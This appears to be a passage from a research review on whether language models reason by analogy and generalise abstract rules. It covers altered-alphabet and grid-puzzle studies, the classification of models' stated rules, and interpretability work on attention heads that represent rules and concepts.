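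They also asked the models directly for neighbouring letters. In the alphabets with letters out of place, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. So GPT-4 could find neighbouring letters when asked, but it may have been unable to work out the rule, map it to a new string and look up the letter all within one short answer.

Lewis and Mitchell tested letter-string analogies with altered alphabets, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across these alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most sharply with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. The gap was smaller on harder problems. When the new string also differed in one other way, such as running backwards,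 people got 36% and GPT-4 27%. With three such differences, people got 26% and GPT-4 20%. When scores are this low, changing the alphabet can't reduce them much further.

The study also altered two other tests. In the digit matrices, Lewis and Mitchell either moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random cell or replaced the digits with symbols. In the story test, the solver reads one story and picks which of two others has the same causal structure. In one example, the first story is about a mule that wants to find out whether some rotten-looking pears are really rotten but cannot reach them. In the matching story, Cindy wants to buy some bad-looking records to find out whether they are really bad but cannot afford them. In the other option, Cindy wants the records, cannot afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. Lewis and Mitchell varied which option came first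 and rewrote the correct one so that it no longer followed the first story sentence by sentence.

| Test and version | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrix, blank in the last cell | 72% | 81% |
| Digit matrix, blank in a random cell | 77% | 48% |
| Matrix with symbols in place of digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, correct option first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, correct option second | 78% | 72% |
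| Stories, original wording | 78% | 86% |
| Stories, correct option rewritten | 70% | 72% |

The test used only 18 stories, so GPT-4's drop in accuracy after the rewriting amounts to five answers out of 36, and people's accuracy also dropped. The order had a larger effect on GPT-4, and people did not show this effect.

The drop in accuracy when the blank is moved in matrix problems is the most useful result for settling the dispute, because these problems involve no alphabet and hardly any counting. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33 points when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank, even though it correctly located the blank in a simple matrix nine times out of nine. Difficulty with counting therefore cannot explain all the failures.

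A defender of the models could propose a different auxiliary difficulty. When the blank is at the end, a model can answer by continuing the text, as it learned to do in training, but it can't do this when the blank is in the middle. This may be right, but if each new failure gets its own auxiliary explanation, no failure could count against the claim that the model reasons by analogy. And if the original score depended on where the blank was, it was a poor guide to how well GPT-4 could find rules in other formats.

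Replacing digits with symbols, by contrast, made almost no difference. Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out the problems in which digits rise or fall, since the symbols had no order. Unfamiliar symbols seem to have mattered little as long as the rule did not depend on their order. This fits GPT-3's success at deleting doubled letters when the alphabet was shuffled.

### Children, adults and a row of symbols

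A model's failure on unfamiliar sequences would be less telling if people struggle with them too. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave similar short problems to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models. The problems used three alphabets, with five problems in each: the ordinary alphabet, the Greek one, and a row of keyboard symbols in a fixed order. Each problem showed the alphabet it used. The models received the Greek letters as names (alpha, beta) because they could already recite them in that form.

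| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children on the ordinary alphabet but 19 points lower on the symbols. It would therefore have been wrong to predict from the ordinary scores that GPT-4o would also do better than the children on an unfamiliar alphabet.

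Two follow-up tests help show whether a model fails because it lacks abstraction or because it has trouble with an auxiliary step. In one, the models only had to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, although its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o did it well in Greek, where its analogy score had already fallen by 22 points. Trouble finding neighbours cannot explain those losses. It could explain much of Llama's, because Llama did badly with the symbols in both tests. The explanation may therefore differ from model to model.

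The other follow-up tested each rule separately. All four models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet, but with the symbols they all had trouble moving back one place or forward two. Stevenson and colleagues take this to mean that the models had no flexible idea of an alphabet as an ordered list that they could apply to a new list on sight. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, similarly interprets Lewis and Mitchell's results as a failure to retrieve, abstract and redescribe.

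The models in this study could write at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, so they had no room to reason in writing. Under that limit, models with higher ordinary scores also tended to have higher symbol scores. The two rankings of the four models have a correlation of 0.8, because only Llama and Claude change places. With so few models, a random order would match at least that well one time in six.

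### Longer and blurrier matrices

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, appeared soon afterwards. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) compared two of them with older language models on altered Raven-style matrices.

Their test is derived from RAVEN, a computer-generated set of matrix puzzles. Each wrong answer option in RAVEN differed from the right one in a single attribute, so a solver could find the answer without looking at the matrix, by picking the most common value of each attribute among the options. A later version, I-RAVEN, removed this shortcut.

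I-RAVEN-X turns each cell into a set of numbers that stand for attributes such as size and colour. It lengthens the rows from three cells to ten and raises the range of values from 10 to as much as 1,000. Under an addition rule, the last number in a row is the sum of the others, so the longer rows involve adding nine numbers instead of two.

| Model | All puzzles, short rows | All puzzles, long rows | Arithmetic rules, short rows | Arithmetic rules, long rows |
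|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 77% | 74% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85% | 74% | 45% | under 1% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 93% | 81% | 86% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 81% | 83% | 75% | 66% |

The long-row figures are for values up to 1,000. The older models had more help, because Camposampiero and colleagues asked them about one attribute at a time and took a majority vote over seven attempts. The reasoning models answered once, but wrote thousands of tokens of working. GPT-4 failed almost completely at long sums, which its overall score doesn't show, partly because many of the puzzles contain no arithmetic rule.

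The original test is a weaker predictor in these results. GPT-4 scored highest on the short rows but below both reasoning models on the long ones. Across five models, including a smaller version of R1, the rank correlation between short-row and long-row scores is only 0.3.

Camposampiero and colleagues then made the long matrices harder to read, to imitate imperfect eyesight. They added as many as ten irrelevant random numbers to each cell and blurred the values, so that a cell might hold 917 with a probability of 0.53, 916 with 0.21 and 918 with 0.26. The extra numbers alone lowered o3-mini's accuracy from 81% to 70%, and the strongest blurring alone lowered it to 76%. With both changes, o3-mini's accuracy fell to 17%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options, and R1's fell from 83% to about 23%.

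Part of o3-mini's collapse may be an artefact of the 25,000-token limit. It averaged over 18,000 tokens on these puzzles, and a missing answer was counted as a choice of the first option. But R1 averaged about 7,000 tokens and fell almost as far, so the limit probably doesn't explain all of it. Both models could handle either kind of noise alone, but not the two combined.

### What is now solved

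In 2024, GPT-4 matched people on analogies in a shuffled alphabet when it could reason in writing and run code. Current models routinely do both, so moving one place along an unfamiliar alphabet is no longer a serious obstacle, and GPT-3's failures are no reason to expect a 2026 model to fail in the same way. Models had also become much better at handling long rows of arithmetic by early 2025.

On the ordinary alphabet, even small models can now do part of the task without such help. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study mainly of models' internal mechanisms, two small open models largely solved successor problems after seeing two examples. Predecessor problems were harder. After two examples, one of the models, Gemma, gave the correct changed letter only 24% of the time, though it always gave the correct last letter, which stays the same. Two years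 earlier, Stevenson and colleagues found the same weakness in much larger models.

### Analogies between distant domains

The two sides of a shuffled-alphabet analogy still look much alike because both are strings of letters. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tests analogies between things that look nothing like each other. Its 200 puzzles use the coloured grids of ARC-AGI, but each rule comes from an everyday object or a physical process. In one puzzle, teal cells stand for ice, red cells for hot water and blue cells for cold water. The ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the total number of cells stays the same. The solver sees only the grids, without this explanation.

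At least six students tried each puzzle once, and 58% of their answers were exactly right. Each model had twelve attempts at each puzzle, and Chen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. On that basis, GPT 5.2 solved 48%, Gemini 3 Pro 29%, Grok 4.1 Fast 19% and Claude Opus 4.5 7%. Because the models had twelve attempts, a fairer comparison may be the share of puzzles that at least two students solved, which was 93.5%.

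The size of the gap is uncertain. One author marked every answer by hand, and counting near misses as correct raises Gemini's score to 43% and the students' to 69%. The models ran at their default reasoning settings, which may have lowered some of their scores. All four date from late 2025, so newer models may do better.

It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from finding an analogy. Chen and colleagues asked the students what each puzzle reminded them of, and those who named a fitting analogy were more likely to solve it (correlation 0.39). The models showed a similar pattern on puzzles about pulleys. Gemini identified the pulley every time and solved 67% of these puzzles, while GPT 5.2, the stronger model overall, never identified it and solved none. This supports Hofstadter's side of the older argument, that finding the right description is a large part of making an analogy.

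Finding the rule also takes knowledge. One puzzle is based on Kepler's second law, which states that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Only one of the six students who tried it succeeded. A solver could also get the answer without using the law, by noticing that the number of purple cells never changes.

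## Do correct answers on grid puzzles come from the intended rule?

Changing a puzzle's symbols can show that a model relies on familiar material, but not which rule it followed. Psychologists distinguish performance, how someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test's designers want to measure. Performance can exceed competence, as when a student passes a geometry exam by memorising old answers, or fall short of it, as when a student who understands geometry fails because the print is too small to read.

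Whether a model finds the intended rule matters for predicting its behaviour under distribution shift. Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 grid puzzles, one by finding the intended rules and the other by finding patterns in the digits that stand for colours. If someone renumbers the colours, the first model will still solve 80 and the second probably won't, a difference that can't be predicted from their original scores.

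### The rules behind the answers

Beger and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to complete grid puzzles and state the rule for each in words. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a 2023 collection of fairly easy puzzles in the ARC format. It has 16 groups, each covering one concept, such as "inside and outside". Each group contains ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks. The human data came from an earlier online study, which showed people the puzzles as coloured images and collected their rules only when their grids were correct.

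With text input and medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right on one attempt, Gemini got 66.0% and Claude got 60.2%. People got 73%. Claude's score rises to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong layout are counted.

The team then sorted the rules by hand into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits the demonstrations in some other way, and a wrong rule does not fit them. To check the sorting, four people independently classified the same 192 rules. Pairs of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Their mean Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.70. That agreement is high enough to trust large differences, but not small ones.

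In the table, the models received text input, worked at medium effort, and could run Python code. The last four columns divide up each solver's correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
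| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. Without Python, o3's share was 32%. The human figure is the least certain, because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since only 9% of the rules that could be classified were unintended or wrong, but the true gap between people and the models may be smaller than it looks.

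Gemini gave a correct grid on about five percentage points more tasks than Claude, but each model gave both a correct grid and the intended rule on about 44% of tasks.

The test grid is a new input, so these data also show how much the rule matters on new inputs. o3 got the test grid right 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. For Gemini, the figures were 95% and 54%. Part of the gap may arise because puzzles that invite shortcuts are also harder in other ways. But o3's grid matched its stated rule in 98% of the cases the team could judge, so few of these failures can be mistakes in applying a good rule.

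### A rule that fails when the colours change

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong test grid. A made-up demonstration shows how it can look right, with 0 for the background and each bar the same size:

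```
1 1 1        0 0 0
0 0 0        0 0 0
3 3 3   ->   3 3 3
0 0 0        0 0 0
2 2 2        0 0 0
```

The intended rule removes the top and bottom bars and leaves the 3s. Gemini's rule finds three shapes of equal size, puts them in the order 1, 2, 3, and removes the 1s and 2s, which also leaves the 3s. Now swap the colours of the top two bars:

```
3 3 3
0 0 0
1 1 1
0 0 0
2 2 2
```

The intended rule leaves the middle bar, which is now made of 1s. Gemini's rule still removes the 1s and 2s, so it leaves the top bar. Only the colours have changed, so this is a surface shift. A correct answer to the first grid would not have predicted the failure on the second.

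Real models have also used a shortcut like the "second-smallest number" one from the first section. In the puzzle about keeping the middle colour, Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers and return the second smallest of them. Gemini's rule was similar, and both models got the right answer.

Some shortcuts give the right answer on every test grid in a puzzle. In one puzzle, the task was to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one. This rule solves all of the puzzle's test grids, but it would fail if a thin cross lay on top of a large solid square. A cross five cells wide fills 9 of the 25 cells in its rectangle (36%), while a square seven cells wide beneath it still shows 40 of its 49 cells (82%), so Claude's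 rule would put the cross at the bottom.

### When the models see images

When the puzzles were images instead of text, o3's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 5.6% without Python. With Python, which let it use image-processing software, its accuracy was 29.2%. It stated the intended rule in 40.0% of those tasks, so it often stated the right rule but failed to produce the right grid. The gap was wider for Gemini, which stated the intended rule in 23.5% of tasks and produced the correct grid in 5.8%. For Claude, the figures were 14.4% and 6.9%. The models often got the grid size wrong or put objects slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in about half of o3's tasks and 77% of Gemini's.

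A low score on image puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail to find rules in material it can read easily. Overall, o3 stated the intended rule more often with text (in about 57% of tasks) than with images.

The comparison with people may be unfair because people saw colours, while the models received digits, which offer shortcuts that colours do not. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would use the same shortcuts. But when o3 was given images, 30% of its correct answers still came with unintended or wrong rules, so the digits can't fully explain these rules. Whether people would use the same shortcuts also matters little for forecasting, because a rule that depends on which number stands for each colour fails when the numbers change, whether a person or a model uses it.

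### Replacing the digits with symbols

Beger and colleagues also tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the usual digits in ARC-AGI puzzles. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as *!* for 0 and *?* for 1, and gave the model the public evaluation puzzles twice in each form. Average accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

They suggest that training on ARC puzzles has overfitted the model to the standard digits, meaning it learned details of the training material that do not matter to the task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also concludes that models are overfitting to both tests, by accident or on purpose, and cites the model that used ARC's colour code unprompted. However, GPT-5.2 may find rows of punctuation harder to read than rows of digits, and this experiment does not separate the two explanations. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1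 puzzles written in symbols, so familiarity with the digits can explain only part of its score.

### Sorting correct answers automatically

Sorting rules by hand is slow. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort them for puzzles made of sequences, grids and three-dimensional blocks. Four language models wrote the puzzle rules as short programs, each with a second program to reverse it. A puzzle passed only if running both programs restored the original input. This check catches faulty programs, but several rules may fit the same examples, so shortcuts remain possible.

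GPT-5-mini sorted each solver's correct answers into three classes based on the solver's written reasoning. Suppose the examples turn [1, 2] into [2, 4] and [3, 4] into [6, 8], and the solver must transform [5, 6].

- **True generalization** means finding the simplest general rule, here "double each number".
- **An inferior rule** works but is too narrow or complicated, such as "double the first number, then double the second".
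- **Surface fitting** means reaching [10, 12] through faulty logic or pattern matching, without a valid general rule.

Ma and colleagues report that many correct answers belonged to the two weaker classes. A computer science student sorted 90 of the correct answers without seeing GPT-5-mini's labels and agreed with 76 of them. This supports the labels, although GPT-5-mini also wrote some of the puzzles and was one of the 14 models tested. The classes are based on simplicity, not on agreement with a human concept as in Beger and colleagues' work.

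The best model overall, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 41% of the puzzles. On a subset of 108 puzzles, it solved 40%, fewer than computer science doctoral students (69%) and computer science undergraduates (48%) but more than other undergraduates (25%).

Ma and colleagues also replaced the symbols in the half of the puzzles that required no outside knowledge. GPT-5's score fell from 41% to 24%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 34% to 33%. GPT-5 ranked first on the original versions but fourth on the altered ones. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.78. The original scores predicted the overall order fairly well, but not which of the leading models would score highest with new symbols.

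### Are the stated rules the ones the models used?

A model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its grid. The close match between rules and grids is reassuring but limited evidence, because different rules can give the same grid. A model could find the answer through a shortcut and then describe the intended rule, or do the reverse.

The stated rule also varies from one attempt to the next. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 tasks three times, and its stated rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of the tasks they could compare. The overall share in each class stayed roughly steady. These results therefore estimate how often a model states a shortcut, but one answer is weak evidence of which rule it will state for the same puzzle next time.

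### Newer models

The main study tested three models from 2025. Two studies from late 2026 come closest to repeating it. Both test whether a model that solves a puzzle once can apply the same rule again, but neither classifies stated rules by hand.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. As well as the usual test grid, each model had to use the rule in five other ways:

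1. Write a program that carries it out.
2. Judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it.
3. Make up a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
5. Work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

| Model | Usual test grid | All five other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% |
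| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% |

On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models got 17% to 64% of the usual test grids right but passed all five other uses on only 1% to 8% of puzzles. Kimi scored lowest on the usual test but did about as well as Claude on the five other uses together.

Part of the drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each use would pass all five only 33% of the time. To allow for this, Beger, Yi and Mitchell retested 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it tried each of the five uses once, and in 20.2% when it tried a single use five times. Much of the inconsistency therefore appears even when the model repeats the same kind of task. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and nobody has measured how people do on the five uses.

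Models also made mistakes with rules they had coded correctly. On public puzzles where they had written a program that passed all the original examples, they still got 16% of the made-up pairs and 10% of the backward problems wrong. On the new puzzles, the error rates were 40% and 30%, from 128 cases each. The models did each task in a fresh session without seeing their program, so these errors show that a model that finds a rule once may fail to find or apply it the next time.

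*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models can solve the same puzzle repeatedly, using 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the eight openly available reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids overall. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its correct answers had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles, so it seems to find a reliable rule for some of them. On many others, success on one grid was a poor predictor of success on the next.

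Having only three demonstrations per puzzle may be part of the problem. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the demonstrations. With three per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles. That rose to 58% with 24 per puzzle, higher than any of the reasoning models, which had only three. More examples rule out more shortcuts, but they also give the network more to learn from.

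The same study offers some evidence that models do form general representations of what a puzzle requires. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that need the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tend to produce similar patterns of internal activity even when their rules and layouts differ. But Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses these patterns to solve the puzzles.

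## What do the mechanisms inside models show about abstraction and generalization?

A model can hold information that it doesn't use to answer, so similar internal activity on similar puzzles doesn't show that the model relies on that activity. Researchers test this by changing the activity and checking whether the answer changes too. Like the rules behind grid-puzzle answers, the mechanism matters for forecasting because it affects which distribution shifts the model can handle.

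### How researchers test a component

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all large language models, splits text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads move information from some positions in the text to others. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, divide a head into a part that determines which positions the information comes from and a part that determines what the head copies.

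Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum. Researchers record a component's output on the first sentence and insert it at the same point while the model processes the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component helps determine the answer. In a related test, ablation, researchers switch a component off and see whether the answers get worse.

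Researchers also compare representations by recording a head's output for many prompts and calculating the cosine similarity of each pair of outputs, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. If a head's outputs for *hot → cold* and *big → small* are similar in both English and French, the head encodes something like "opposite". Similarity alone can't establish that the model uses this information. Kendiukhov makes the same point about other methods that read a model's activity without changing it.

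### Turning words into variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used both methods on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The team included Taylor Webb, first author of the study that began the dispute over letter strings. They gave the model lines of three tokens that followed one of two rules. Under the ABA rule, the third token repeats the first, and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. Here is an ABA problem:

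```
dog  cup  dog
sun  key  sun
hat  pen  ?
```

The answer is *hat*. In the experiment, the tokens were random and often only fragments of words, so the model could not have learned which ones go together. It got 95% of the problems right. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used sequences with the same structure to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules.

Yang and colleagues proposed that three groups of attention heads solve the problem in turn:

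1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, compare the third token of each complete line with the two before it. In both lines it matches the first token, so these heads mark its position with the variable A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, draw on the ends of the complete lines. Both carry an A, so these heads predict that the unfinished line will also end in A.
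3. **Retrieval heads**, in the late layers, find the token that A stands for in the unfinished line and copy it, which gives *hat*.

To test this, Yang and colleagues needed to separate the rule from the words. They paired problems like the one above with ABB problems that have the same answer:

```
cup  dog  dog
key  sun  sun
pen  hat  ?
```

When they copy a head's output from this problem into the first one, the answer stays the same if the head carries the word *hat*. If the head carries the rule "repeat the second token", the answer to the first problem should change to *pen*. To find retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped only the two words in the last line. Copying a head's output should then change the answer if the head carries the actual word, but not if it carries only the variable A.

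They scored each head by how far patching it moved the model towards the new answer. The effect of a patch is how much it raises the model's score for *pen* relative to its score for *hat*. If *hat* leads by 4 points before the patch and by 1 point after, the effect is 3.

Fairly few heads had clear effects, and their layers came in the predicted order. When Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of a correct answer soon fell to nearly zero. With low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all the heads in the model to do as much damage.

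The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads grouped mainly by variable, but they also kept traces of the actual tokens. Still, a simple classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on an entirely different set. The heads therefore represent the rule in a form that does not depend on the tokens, along with some information about the tokens themselves.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tested how well that rule signal carries over to new words in three smaller models. The experiment inserted the output of the induction heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the ABA rule reached 83% whether or not the two prompts shared any words. With different words, the benefit was 69% as large as with shared words in Gemma 2 2B, and 52% as large in Qwen 3 4B. In these two models, the rule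 signal seems to depend partly on the words used in the examples.

The same study found that the three groups of heads were already active after a single example, when Gemma got only 17% of ABA problems right. Inserting the activity of all three groups from a ten-example prompt raised its accuracy to 88%. Performance can therefore also fall short of competence when a mechanism is present but its signal is weak.

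Gentner's structure mapping is the theory of concepts that best fits this mechanism, since the mechanism drops the identity of the objects and keeps a relation between them. But it involves only one relation, sameness, and no connected system of relations like the one that links the sun's mass to the planets' orbits.

### Varied data and abstraction

Something in training must produce these heads. To find out what, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB problems and varied the training data. To measure abstraction, they averaged the activity at the third token over many ABA examples and, separately, over many ABB examples. Then, in a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average to switch the rule inside the model. The flip rate is the share of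 problems in which the model then gives the answer that the other rule requires. A high flip rate means that the model represents the rule separately from the tokens and uses that representation to answer.

| What varied in training | Flip rate, least varied data | Flip rate, most varied data | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training problems | near 0% (200 problems) | 100% (100,000 or more) | 10,000 tokens |
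| Size of vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens) | close to 100% (500 or more) | as listed |
| Number of rules | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) | 100 tokens |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% (all tokens) | 98% (no tokens) | probably 100 tokens |

The models with the fewest training problems also failed on new problems, so their low flip rate is no surprise. The last row is more useful. Suppose fruit words appear only as A in training, and tool words only as B. In *apple hammer apple*, the model can identify the rule without comparing the first and third words, because a fruit in third place already means the rule is ABA. All the models scored near the ceiling on familiar data, however many tokens had a fixed role, so nobody could have told from those scores that the flip rate had fallen from 98% to almost nothing.

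Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that tools played A and fruits played B. A model that compares tokens should still succeed, while one that relies on fruits meaning A should fail. With a vocabulary of 100, models trained without fixed roles did well on the reversed test, but models trained with only fixed roles failed. These models had scored nearly the same on familiar problems, so those scores would not have predicted which ones failed.

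With larger vocabularies, however, models passed the reversed test even when every token had a fixed role in training. The meaning of the fall in flip rate from 98% to near 0% therefore depends on the vocabulary size. Li and Webb do not state the size alongside that result, but their training curves for the same manipulation use 100 tokens. If the fall comes from those runs, abstraction and generalization declined together. If it comes from models with a larger vocabulary, those models passed the reversed test without the symbolic mechanism, and the flip rate is a poor guide to generalization. Li and Webb do not identify any flip rates as coming from models with fixed roles and a larger vocabulary, so nobody can yet say whether abstraction and generalization go together in those models.

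Even at 100 tokens, the evidence has two problems. Li and Webb measured the flip rates for fixed roles on reversed problems, so the flip rate and the reversed test are not independent checks. They also report very different flip rates for what seems to be the same condition. With two rules, 100 tokens and no fixed roles, the flip rate is 5% in the experiment on the number of rules but 98% in the one on fixed roles, if that also used 100 tokens. Li and Webb report measuring all these flip rates when accuracy first reached 95%, which counts against longer training as the explanation, although with small vocabularies the flip rate did rise sharply long after accuracy had levelled off.

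The rise from 5% to 95% after adding rules may be partly due to the length of the patterns as well as their variety. The ten rules covered patterns of five tokens, such as ABCBA, while the original two covered patterns of three.

The general result is still persuasive because it appeared in several experiments and did not depend on the network's design. A simple network without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs with a vocabulary of 10,000. Li and Webb got similar results on another task, in which the model had to remember which attribute went with which name. In both tasks, varied data make shortcuts less useful, much as longer strings and altered alphabets do in a test.

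A larger network did not become abstract sooner. With only 50 tokens, the flip rate when accuracy levelled off was 96% for a two-layer network and 0% for a twelve-layer network. The larger network reached high accuracy much earlier, but its flip rate took about 6.5 times as long to rise. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut and had to learn the rule.

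### Analogies between two domains

In an ABA problem, the model carries a rule from one line of tokens to another. Comparing an atom to the solar system is harder because the solver must work out which object in one corresponds to which in the other. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a miniature version of this problem with two different sets of invented objects, where the relations within each set formed the same pattern. A small transformer learned the relations and some of the matching pairs, then had to supply pairs it had not seen.

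Models first memorised the facts, then learned to combine two relations in a chain, and only later learned to match objects across the sets. Models trained on only 100 kinds of relation never learned the analogy, and those trained on 1,000 sometimes learned it and then lost it as training continued. Networks of medium width learned the analogy more often than narrower or wider ones, though Minegishi and colleagues caution that some effects of size may come from the training settings.

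In the models that succeeded, the internal representations of the two sets had lined up according to the objects' roles. The model could then get from any object to its counterpart by adding the same vector f:

counterpart ≈ object + f

This is close to Gentner's structure mapping. Minegishi and colleagues found signs of a similar alignment across the layers of pretrained language models. But their task makes the roles unusually easy to identify. Ten objects in a set form only 90 ordered pairs, so with the usual 10,000 kinds of relation, almost every pair has its own relation. In ordinary knowledge, relations such as "causes" or "is larger than" hold between many pairs, so a solver has to tell roles apart by how the relations connect.

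### The heads that produce the answer

Yang and colleagues changed the tokens but kept the layout the same. Real inputs also vary in layout. For example, a question may be multiple choice instead of open. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether models represent a concept the same way when the format changes. They used seven concepts, including "opposite" and "past tense", in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English.

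They ranked the attention heads in two ways. For the first ranking, they gave the model examples with the relation scrambled, such as *house → cold* and *eagle → small*, followed by *clean → ?*. They then inserted a head's average output from proper examples of opposites. The head's causal effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer, *dirty*:

causal effect = P(right answer, with the patch) − P(right answer, without it)

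For the second ranking, they calculated the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts. The head's concept score is the Spearman correlation between these similarities and a table that contains 1 for each pair that shares a concept, whatever the prompts' formats, and 0 for every other pair.

Each ranking yields a vector. If a(h) is the output of head h at the last token of the prompt, and K is the number of heads included, then:

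- function vector = the sum of a(h) over the K heads with the largest causal effects
- concept vector = the sum of a(h) over the K heads with the highest concept scores

The two rankings pick out mostly different heads:

| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | In the top 20 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

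The heads that do most to produce the answer are mostly different from those that encode the concept most consistently, but the two sets of 100 share 28 heads. Two random sets of 100 from the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would share about ten. Function vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice.

Opiełka and colleagues then used the vectors to steer the model. They mixed examples of opposites with translations into French, which normally led the model to translate the next word. For *salty*, Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and *sweet* only 2%. They added a vector for "opposite" to the model's internal activity and recorded which token gained the most probability:

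| Source of the "opposite" vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | *sweet*, +56 points | *sweet*, +49 points |
| Open questions in French | *su* (as in *sucré*), +31 points | *sweet*, +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 points | *sweet*, +35 points |

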